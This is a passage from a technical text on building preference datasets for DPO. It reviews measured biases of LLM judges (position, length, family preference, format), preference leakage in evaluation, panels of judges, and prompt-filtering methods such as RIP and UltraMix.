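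Later pipelines do not settle the question. Tülu 3 gained 3.4 points from preference training after an extensive SFT stage, but its SFT data came from many sources of varying quality. LLM-jp-4 is closer to the arrangement that Sharma and colleagues found unhelpful, since gpt-oss-120b wrote most of its SFT responses and also judged its preference pairs. An important difference is that both responses in each LLM-jp-4 pair come from the model in training. The judge's choices therefore show which of the model's own tendencies to keep and which to drop, information that SFT on another model's text cannot provide.

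## Errors and biases in the judge's labels

A judge sometimes picks the worse response, and it matters a lot for training whether these mistakes are random or systematic. Systematic mistakes, or biases, lean in one direction, for example towards longer responses.

Random error weakens the training signal but does not redirect it. Suppose a good property appears in 60 percent of the responses that a perfect judge would choose and in 20 percent of those it would reject, a ratio of 3. If random errors reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the ratio becomes

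$$\frac{0.6(1-\varepsilon) + 0.2\,\varepsilon}{0.2(1-\varepsilon) + 0.6\,\varepsilon}.$$

With a fifth of the labels reversed, this is 0.52 / 0.28, or about 1.9. The ratio stays above 1 for any error rate below one half, so DPO still moves the model towards the property, and a larger dataset can make up for the weaker signal.

Collecting more data does not remove a judge's bias. If a judge gives extra credit for length, it will choose long responses more often than their quality justifies, however many pairs it labels, and a larger dataset makes that pattern easier for a model to learn.

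Recent measurements confirm that AI labels are biased and show that they can also contain considerable noise. Lambert's rule of thumb was that they have little noise but more bias than human labels.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge the same two responses in both orders. If the winner changes, the verdict depended on something other than the responses.

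Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 newspaper articles about science and asked four judges to compare the summaries. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three smaller judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used judges from four open-weight model families on general prompts. All three found large effects:

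| Judge | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts after a swap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 24–25% | Zarei and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
| GPT-5-mini | 27–49% | Zarei and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33–53% | Zarei and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
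| Gemma 2 | 79% | Awuni and colleagues |

Random error alone could produce some of these reversals, but not the highest rates. If a judge picks response X with probability $p$ regardless of X's position, two independent verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Across all the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, 55.4 percent of pairs reversed, so the order must have influenced the verdicts.

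The position a judge favours can vary between studies, even for the same model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the second response won 83 percent of GPT-4o-mini's order-dependent verdicts and 87 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions.

The layout of the prompt may explain some of these differences. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52 percent of pairs, and whichever came second on 1 percent. When they put the article after the summaries, the figures were 7 and 26 percent. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

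Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell the responses apart. The summaries in their study were all close in length and content, so the reversal rates are more relevant to pairs written by a single model than to a varied pool like UltraFeedback's.

Scoring responses one at a time prevents bias from the order of the responses, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores still depend on the order of items in the rubric. Balancing that order changed the top-ranked response for 21 to 38 percent of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120b, the least biased judge in the study.

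A finished dataset does not show which response the judge saw first, so if the builder shuffles the order, position bias becomes random error. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between two descriptions of the same item, and found that order decided the choice for 40 percent of items in a typical run. With shuffled orders, about half of those labels would be right by chance, so around 20 percent of all labels would be wrong. A fixed order is much worse, because if the larger model's response always comes first, a judge that favours the first position will systematically favour that model's style.

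The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where the same response wins both times. This doubles the number of requests and shrinks the dataset. Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the judge had on pairs where its choice changed with the order.

Zarei and colleagues tried to make the verdicts themselves more stable by letting the judge answer "Equal" and asking it to write an analysis of each summary before comparing them. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent in all eight settings, compared with judging the same criteria without either change. The "Equal" option alone sometimes increased disagreement.

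This consistency leaves a dataset builder with fewer usable pairs. With both the written analysis and the "Equal" option, the judge named the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons, because it so often answered "Equal" both times. With the written analysis but no "Equal" option, that share was 37 to 73 percent. The verdicts became more consistent, but the study had no human labels to test whether they also became more accurate.

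### Repeated ranking

A builder can also repeat each judgement several times and discard the prompts on which the judge is inconsistent. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, collected responses from seven models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank the seven responses to each prompt five times, shuffling their order each time. Only 8.4 percent of top-ranked responses came top all five times, and 20.2 percent of bottom-ranked ones came bottom all five times.

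Devine measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's $W$. For $m$ rankings of $n$ responses,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}.$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each response's rank total and the average total. $W$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every response has the same total. If a judge ranks the four ice responses three times and gives the order A, C, B, D twice and C, A, B, D once, $W$ is 0.91. If the three orders are instead A, C, B, D; B, A, C, D; and C, B, D, A, $W$ is only 0.38, and a strict filter would drop the prompt.

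For each prompt, Devine combined the five rankings and paired the best response with the worst. He then trained an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model on different parts of the data, using ORPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model:

| Training data | MT-Bench, six languages | Belebele, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.42 | 66.4 |
| All prompts | 7.71 | 53.5 |
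| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 | 66.2 |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 | 60.2 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 | 66.9 |
| Random 50% | 7.47 | not reported |

MT-Bench is a chat test on which GPT-4 Turbo scores responses out of 10, and Belebele is a multiple-choice reading test. The consistent half scored 0.44 points higher on MT-Bench than the random half and did better in all six languages. This is the most useful comparison because the two halves are the same size.

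The evidence is limited, though, because the dataset was small and the same model family supplied both the labels and the MT-Bench scores. Belebele does not depend on an AI judge, but its results are erratic, with the consistent half scoring well below both the larger and the smaller selection. The filter also tends to remove prompts whose responses are similar in quality, so some of the benefit may come from larger quality gaps rather than fewer wrong labels.

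Five rankings also require five times as many judge calls as one. Repetition cannot reveal a bias that is the same every time, so a judge that always ranked longer responses higher would have a perfect $W$.

### Length bias

Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. In the summaries that Zarei and colleagues first collected, the longer summary won about 74 percent of decided comparisons, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the loser.

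They then gave every summary a budget of 10 percent of its article's length. Because models are poor at hitting a word count, a program counted the words and asked the model to revise its summary until it was close enough to the target. One model's first drafts were within 10 percent of the target only 7 percent of the time, and the best model's were 60 percent of the time. With the budget, the longer summary won 57 percent of decided comparisons, and the average gap in length was about one word.

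The original 74 percent may not have been entirely bias, because a longer summary can include more of the article. The length budget removed this real advantage along with any bias toward length. Most measurements of length bias have the same problem, since longer responses often contain more useful information.

DPO easily passes length bias in the labels on to the model. Its loss uses $s_\theta(y)$, a sum over the tokens of a response, so longer responses contribute more terms. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that when the chosen response is longer, DPO pushes the model towards redundant output. The paper's remedy reduces the influence of length in the loss. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it cut the average response on AlpacaEval 2 from 393 to 308 tokens, while the score rose from 40.2 to 44.0.

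### Length control in Olmo 3

A builder can also control response length in the data. The best-documented example is *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's successor to Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The preference data for its chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, included pairs labelled by a GPT judge and strong-versus-weak pairs.

Both the GPT-judged pairs and the strong-versus-weak pairs had a length bias. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the strong-versus-weak pairs. The GPT judge tended to choose longer responses, and the larger model tended to write them, so dropping the judge would not have removed the bias.

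Models trained on such data became much more verbose. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, a talk on applying research to Olmo 3, report that preference training improved scores on hallucination tests, but the model seemed to hallucinate more in use. The team traced this to length bias.

The developers limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data. They chose the limit by training models with several different cutoffs and comparing benchmark scores, response lengths and their own impressions of the responses. They did not apply the limit to all the data because they considered longer outputs useful for reasoning tasks.

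After DPO, the model with length control scored lower on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and MATH than the model without it, because models tend to do better on these tests when they write more. The model with shorter answers almost always did better in the team's informal tests, and the developers accepted the lower benchmark scores.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, produced a better final model when it started from the length-controlled model, even though the more verbose model had scored higher before this stage. Scores also improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while runs that started from the verbose model tended to become unstable or get worse earlier. The 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after length-controlled DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning.

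The developers tentatively attribute the advantage to the limit of about 8,000 tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model's responses during reinforcement learning, since a concise model can do more within that limit. If they are right, a higher limit might shrink the advantage. In any case, the result suggests that a preference dataset should not be judged only by the scores immediately after DPO.

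Unlike LLM-jp-4's limit on the ratio of the two lengths, a limit on the absolute difference mainly removes pairs with very long responses and has little effect on short answers. For example, the pair of ice responses A and D failed the ratio test but easily meets a 100-token limit. Neither limit guarantees balance, because the chosen response can still be somewhat longer in most of the remaining pairs.

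### A judge's preference for its own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency applied to responses from other models in the judge's family, such as when a large Qwen model favours the responses of a small one.

Both biases are easy to confuse with accurate judgments of quality. If Qwen models write the best responses, a fair Qwen judge will often choose them. Awuni and colleagues showed that the obvious measure, comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, can be misleading. Qwen appeared strongly biased and Yi unbiased, but these results almost exactly followed the strength of each family's responses.

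The study's better measure keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge. Qwen responses received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent on average from the other three. Yi responses, the weakest in the study, received 49.7 percent from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others. In all four families, responses received more support from their own family's judge than from the others. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. Controlling for human judgements of the responses did not reduce this difference.

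The judges' preference for text from their own family may come partly from familiarity. A language model can calculate the probability of a text, and the judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token. A statistical adjustment for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61 percent, but it does not prove that familiarity is the cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained even among the outputs that were most predictable to a judge, clearly on a coding benchmark but only barely on a health one.

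Not all judges show self-preference. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Żatuchin found no detectable self-preference in 21,828 choices by five models (estimate 1.9 percentage points, 95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). These models were older, and each choice was between a human-written and a model-written text, whereas a preference pair usually contains two model-written responses.

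Żatuchin found that the models all preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human-written ones, choosing them 77 to 95 percent of the time depending on the model, while people chose them only 36 percent of the time. A dataset that mixes human and AI responses could therefore have a large bias even if no judge favours its own model family.

A judge's preference for its own model family can bias a preference dataset when models from that family wrote some of the responses, as in UltraFeedback and Tülu 3. An advantage of a few points would put slightly too many of that family's responses among the chosen ones, and DPO would move the model towards their style. Using a judge from a family that wrote none of the responses can reduce the risk. If the same model wrote both responses in a pair, family preference cannot favour either one, though the judge may still prefer text that is more familiar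 to it.

### Preference leakage

A related problem appears after training, when developers test the new model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that produced the training data is related to the judge that evaluates the trained model, which they call the student. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness:

- **Same model:** one model both generates the data and judges the student.
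- **Inheritance:** one of the two learned from the other, for example by training on its outputs.
- **Same family:** both belong to one series or share a design and training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate student on each set of responses with SFT, starting from the same base model. The three generators then served as judges, comparing the students' responses on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

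The preference leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student. Write $\text{WR}(i,j)$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to student $i$, when students $i$ and $j$ compete. For student $i$, the relative advantage from having its own generator as judge is

$$\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)}, \qquad \text{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\text{WR}(i,i) + \text{WR}(i,j)}{2}.$$

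The score is the average of this quantity for the two students. It would be zero if both judges were fair and agreed, and 20 percent if each judge gave its own student 60 percent of the wins and the other student 40 percent.

With students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6 percent for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger base model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Every large effect involved Gemini, so the experiment does not show that every pair of judges would favour their own students this strongly.

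Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini to compare the types of relatedness:

| Relationship between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method mattered too. In a version closer to the datasets described here, the related models only labelled pairs of existing UltraFeedback responses, and the students learned from those labels through DPO. The score was 5.2 percent, which makes sense because a judge that picks between two responses influences a student's style less than a model that writes them. The problem is therefore more serious when the judge's family also generates the responses.

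A judge from the same family as the model used to build the training data inflates the evaluation because it favours the same features. Suppose GPT-4o labels the pairs and slightly favours a particular tone and layout. DPO makes that tone and layout more common in the student model's responses. If another GPT model then runs the evaluation, it rewards the same features, and the score rises even if people see no improvement. This can happen without the judge recognising the student. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' responses, the judges did no better than guessing, though a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time.

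Even modest score inflation can change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues reported a family preference of 6.7 points, while neighbouring models in the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0 were typically 1.09 points apart. Developers can avoid the problem by evaluating with an unrelated judge, with people, or with questions that have checkable answers.

Developers who have to use a judge related to the student model can try to correct its verdicts. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on pairs with human labels, measuring how much more often the judge wrongly favoured a related student than wrongly rejected it. Calibration on a separate set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 points to 7.3, but telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help.

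### Format bias

Format bias is a preference for a particular layout, such as headings, lists or bold type, regardless of content. DPO reinforces the favoured layout like any other spurious feature.

Li and colleagues measured how much formatting and style contribute to preference leakage. They had another model rewrite the student models' responses to remove distinctive formatting while keeping the meaning, then repeated the evaluation with a newer Gemini judge. The leakage score fell from 17.5 to 9.8 percent for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, and from 18.8 to 14.5 percent for the Llama and Gemini pair. Removing stylistic habits such as tone and sentence rhythm had a similar effect, but changing individual words made less difference for both pairs.

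These figures measure how much formatting contributes to favouritism between related models, not how often a bulleted list wins a comparison. Rewriting responses before judging doesn't reliably reduce this bias. In the test with human labels, paraphrasing slightly increased it, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. A builder who rewrites responses for the judge also has to decide whether to train on the originals, which still contain the formatting.

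### Panels of judges

A vote among several judges might cancel out their individual weaknesses, but it works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models could outperform a single large judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tasks asked how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and each item had labels from 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges as

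$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine votes. In the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

On the main dataset, the panel of nine judges reached 72.0 percent accuracy, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated voting methods barely helped. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

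These tasks differ from rating open-ended responses, but Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs. Comparing panels with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panels, because a builder may not know in advance which judge is best. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2025) specifically studied building preference datasets and found that GPT-4o alone was more consistent than a jury or a debate among models.

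Panels are more useful against a bias that differs between judges than against one they share. If each judge favours responses from its own model family, a panel that represents the families equally can balance those preferences. But if every judge rates longer responses higher, the panel will too.

### Do the labels survive a second opinion?

Another way to check a dataset is to score its responses with a separate model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five open preference datasets, using the reward model FsfairX. In four of them (the Tülu 3 data, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Agreement was higher for the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to detect than a small difference in helpfulness.

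It would be a mistake to conclude that 20 to 30 percent of the labels are wrong. FsfairX is itself an 8-billion-parameter model trained on preference data, and it makes errors too. If the original label is right with probability $a$ and the reward model with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

If a labeller and a reward model make independent errors and are each right 85 percent of the time, they agree on 74.5 percent of pairs. If the labeller is right 90 percent of the time and the reward model 80 percent, they agree on 74 percent. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish these cases.

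If two labellers agree on 75 percent of pairs that have a clear winner, their error rates must add up to at least 25 points, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Their total error can be higher, because they can also make the same mistake. For example, if both favour long responses, they may both choose a longer response that is worse, and comparing their labels won't reveal the error.

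Many disagreements may also concern pairs with no clear winner. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some preferences are arbitrary or involve nearly identical responses. HelpSteer, whose ratings come from people, supports this explanation, because its agreement rate is in the same range and the reward model scored many of its paired responses almost equally. Human annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another at a similar rate, so 70 to 80 percent agreement is not unusual for preference data.

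A better test is whether removing the disputed pairs improves the trained model. Djuhera and colleagues used agreement with the reward model FsfairX as one of several filters to build their dataset UltraMix, which outperformed the larger Tülu 3 data. But they found that filtering on the reward model's scores alone was not enough, and their other filters selected for prompt quality and task type. The improvement therefore doesn't show how many of the disputed labels were wrong. Agreement with a second model is most useful for finding pairs to recheck, ideally by a person or a method that does not depend on another model's ratings.

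## Choosing and filtering the prompts

A correct label is of little use if the prompt is too vague for any response to be clearly good, or so easy that every response is good. Developers can discard such prompts before collecting responses and labels, or after seeing the responses.

The simplest source of prompts is the SFT dataset. But Lambert warns in a textbook chapter on rejection sampling that reusing every SFT prompt can cause overfitting, and adds that the literature poorly documents how prompts are chosen. Another source is WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Its prompts are more varied but need much more cleaning.

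### What a filter can read

Some filters use only the prompt, so a developer can run them before generating any responses. Filters that use the responses take more compute, because the developer has to generate the responses first, but they can find problems that aren't apparent from the prompt's wording.

| Filter | Text it reads | Example of a prompt it removes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Prompt | "why does ice float on water?? answer in 2 sentences" | Almost the same as another prompt |
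| Test-set overlap | Prompt | "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" | Appears in the benchmark TruthfulQA |
| Topic | Prompt | "Paint an iceberg at sunset" | A text model cannot do it |
| Clarity | Prompt | "ice water thing" | Contains no clear request |
| Difficulty rating | Prompt | "Is ice cold?" | Too easy |
| Weak-model test | Response | "What is ice made of?" | A small model already answers it well |
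| Rejecting Instruction Preferences | Responses | A page of film dialogue with no request | The worst response is short and poor |

Duplicate prompts give one request extra weight in training. Exact copies are easy to find, and a developer can catch near-copies by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used this method to select prompts with little overlap in meaning.

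Overlap with test sets is a more serious problem. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions may score well on them without improving at anything else. The usual check looks for long runs of words that a training prompt shares with a test question, so it can miss paraphrases and translations. It also covers only the benchmarks the developer thought to include. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where AI agents trained models of their own, one agent removed 92,477 rows of training data on the first day. On the second day, it checked ten more benchmarks and removed another 113,686 rows.

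Topic filters are often simple rules. *WildReward* (2026), which builds training data for reward models from WildChat, kept only English and Chinese conversations. It removed prompts that required images, web searches or a missing document, along with questions about the model's identity. It also removed prompts of fewer than five words, a rule that would discard clear questions such as "Why does ice float?"

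Clarity and difficulty require judgement, so developers usually ask a language model to rate them. Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate every prompt in five open preference datasets. In four of the datasets, it rated more than 75 percent of the prompts as "good" or "excellent". In the fifth, HelpSteer, it rated 35 percent as "average" or worse, often because they lacked context or did not make clear what the user wanted.

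A difficulty filter can also test how well a model answers a prompt, instead of asking for an opinion on how hard the prompt is. *RMB* dropped a prompt if an AI judge gave the answer from Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, more than 4 points. This removes prompts that most newer models would also answer well, although what counts as easy depends on the model being trained.

### Rejecting Instruction Preferences

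Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP) judges a prompt entirely by its responses. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, based it on two hypotheses: that poor prompts tend to produce poor responses, and that the quality of those responses varies more. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model in training writes many responses to each prompt, 64 in the main experiment.
2. A reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
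3. A program records the rejected response's reward, its length, and the difference in reward between the two responses.
4. The prompt stays in the dataset only if it passes a threshold on all three.

In the notation used earlier for reward models, the conditions are

$$r(x,y_r) \ge \tau_1, \qquad \text{length}(y_r) \ge \tau_2, \qquad r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) \le \tau_3.$$

RIP therefore keeps prompts whose worst response is fairly good, fairly long and not far behind the best one. Yu and colleagues tried several thresholds and got the best results by setting each at the median of the dataset. The worst response had to score at least 0.126 and have a length of at least 1,878, apparently in characters, and the best response could score at most 0.042 higher.

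Here are three prompts with invented scores:

| Prompt | Best reward | Worst reward | Gap | Length of worst response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain to a ten-year-old why ice floats, and describe an experiment to try at home." | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.030 | 2,100 | Kept |
| "ice water thing" | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 400 | Fails all three conditions |
| "Why does ice float on water? Answer in two sentences." | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.030 | 170 | Fails on length |

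The vague prompt fails because the model has to guess what it means. Some responses explain why ice floats, others describe how to make iced water, and a few may ask what the user wants. The best of 64 responses can still be good, but the worst will probably follow an unhelpful reading.

The worst response is a more sensitive test of a prompt when there are more responses. Suppose each response has a 5 percent chance of misreading the prompt. The chance that at least one of $N$ responses does so is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 10 percent with two responses, 34 percent with eight and 96 percent with 64. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, filtering also helped more as the number of responses grew, raising reward on a validation set by 0.0039 with eight responses and 0.0067 with 64.

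A good prompt can also have a low worst score. For example, a clear but difficult mathematics problem can produce one excellent response and one very poor one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with large reward gaps are not necessarily low quality.

RIP removed all the WildChat prompts that GPT-4 Turbo rated as low-quality, which made up 31.6 percent of the set. The rejected response's reward was the most informative signal. Filtering on it alone left 7.9 percent low-quality prompts, compared with 14.5 percent for length alone and 26.5 percent for the reward gap alone.

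### Results of RIP

The main experiments used WildChat prompts to train two Llama models with DPO. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 compare a model's responses with reference responses. WildBench scores responses to difficult requests from real users.

| Model and training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before DPO | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
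| All prompts | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Prompts rated useful by a 405B model | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before DPO | – | 38.9 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| All prompts | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

For the smaller model, RIP discarded 77 percent of the prompts and improved all three scores. The improvement did not come from longer responses, since the average AlpacaEval response was shorter after training on the filtered data (2,048 characters compared with 2,134).

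RIP's advantage over a prompt judge depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval, RIP scored 12.3 points higher than filtering with the 405-billion-parameter judge. On Arena-Hard, the difference was 1.1 points, within the margin of error. A version of the prompt judge with a finer rating scale scored 45.2 on WildBench, almost the same as RIP.

Most of RIP's benefit seems to come from the two conditions on the rejected response. Without the limit on the reward gap, 6,762 prompts remained and the smaller model still reached 57.1 on AlpacaEval. In a test on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings and two responses per prompt, the best version filtered prompts only by setting a minimum length for the rejected response, and it raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.2 to 34.6.

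Avoiding very bad rejected responses explains some of RIP's benefit, but not its large gain on AlpacaEval. Yu and colleagues tested this by keeping all 20,000 prompts and taking the rejected response from the 25th percentile of scores instead of using the lowest-scoring one. The AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 48.4 to 48.2, while Arena-Hard and WildBench rose by about 3 points each.

RIP can also help create new prompts. In Self-RIP, the model reads eight prompts that passed the filter and writes a similar one, which the filter then checks. Training on 18,812 such prompts gave an AlpacaEval score of 60.2, compared with 49.1 for prompts modelled on unfiltered examples. But the final filtering step lowered the Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 42.1 and the WildBench score from 44.8 to 42.5.

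### A test that reversed the rule

Djuhera and colleagues reported that RIP-style filtering made models worse when they applied it to HelpSteer3, a newer dataset of human preferences. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the average benchmark score fell by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs whose label agreed with a separate reward model raised the averages by 0.72 and 0.37 points, respectively.

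However, they did not apply the same rule:

| Signal | Yu and colleagues | Djuhera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response's reward | Keep the higher half | Not used |
| Rejected response's length | Keep the longer half | Not used |
| Reward gap | Keep the smaller half | Keep the largest 40 percent |

RIP's third condition keeps prompts with small reward gaps, but Djuhera and colleagues describe the method as maximizing the gap. The mistake is understandable, because an appendix to *R.I.P.* reverses the condition's inequality sign in several places. The main text and the other experiments make the correct direction clear.

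The HelpSteer3 result is consistent with the findings of Yu and colleagues, who also found that keeping only large gaps is harmful. In their WildChat experiments, training on the half with larger gaps lowered the validation reward from 0.1831 to 0.1799, while training on the half with smaller gaps raised it to 0.1854.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested the reversed rule on their larger collection of data, where it made almost no difference. That comparison is hard to trust because, when they combined the rule with a filter for prompt quality, the reported scores for both models were identical on all 14 benchmarks to those of an early version of their own dataset. Separate training runs would not normally match so exactly, so the table may contain a copying error.

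*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used RIP in its original direction to build training data from WildChat. It kept pairs with a reward gap of at most 1 and a rejected response scoring at least −1, on the scale of a different reward model. It also reused the minimum length of 1,878, which was the median for one model's responses to one set of prompts, so there is no reason to expect it to be best elsewhere.

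### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues filtered both prompts and responses to build their own dataset, UltraMix. They wanted to improve on TuluDPO, which had given the best results of the five datasets they studied. TuluDPO is their name for the 272,898 preference pairs from Tülu 3.

They first kept only pairs whose prompt was at least "good" and harder than "very easy", and whose chosen response received a higher reward model score than the rejected one. Next they removed pairs whose chosen response scored below the 25th percentile within each general dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs, they raised the cutoff to the 80th percentile so that code would not dominate the mixture. When several datasets contained the same prompt, they kept the version with the highest-scoring chosen response.

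Filtering left 170,000 pairs. Average scores were slightly higher than with TuluDPO, but coding and instruction-following scores fell. The filters had removed a disproportionate share of prompts that asked for information or reasoning.

Djuhera and colleagues therefore added back about 17,000 pairs, mainly for mathematics and code, and then 3,000 for information and reasoning. For these 3,000, they accepted even prompts of "average" quality if the chosen response scored well.

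| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B average | Qwen 2.5 7B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First version of UltraMix | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final dataset is 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO and raised the average by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. It also did better on six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Training Llama took 8 GPU hours instead of 11.

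When Djuhera and colleagues added the last 3,000 pairs to UltraMix, less than 2 percent of the dataset, the average score rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points for all eight models. Any one of these increases could be noise, but it is unlikely that all eight are. The experiment does not show whether the topics of the new prompts mattered or whether any 3,000 extra pairs would have helped.

No single filter produced all of the improvement. Filtering on prompt quality alone gave averages of 53.3 for Llama and 58.2 for Qwen, below unfiltered TuluDPO. The full recipe without the reward model's check on the labels also fell short, at 52.9 and 58.8. When Djuhera and colleagues applied only that check, removing pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores, TuluDPO's averages rose to 54.9 and 60.5. These increases were almost half of UltraMix's gain for Llama and over a third for Qwen.

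UltraMix may overlap with the TruthfulQA test set, because UltraFeedback, one of its sources, takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. The published recipe has no step for removing such overlap. TruthfulQA was also where Llama gained the most, rising from 56.8 with TuluDPO to 63.3 with UltraMix. The overlap probably does not explain this gain, because training on UltraFeedback alone gave a TruthfulQA score of only 50.3. Without TruthfulQA, UltraMix would still be ahead of TuluDPO by an average of 1.7 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen.

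### Prompts that are too difficult

The UltraMix filter removes only the easiest prompts, on the assumption that a model learns more from harder ones. However, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some preference pairs are too difficult for the model being trained, and that including them makes it perform worse.

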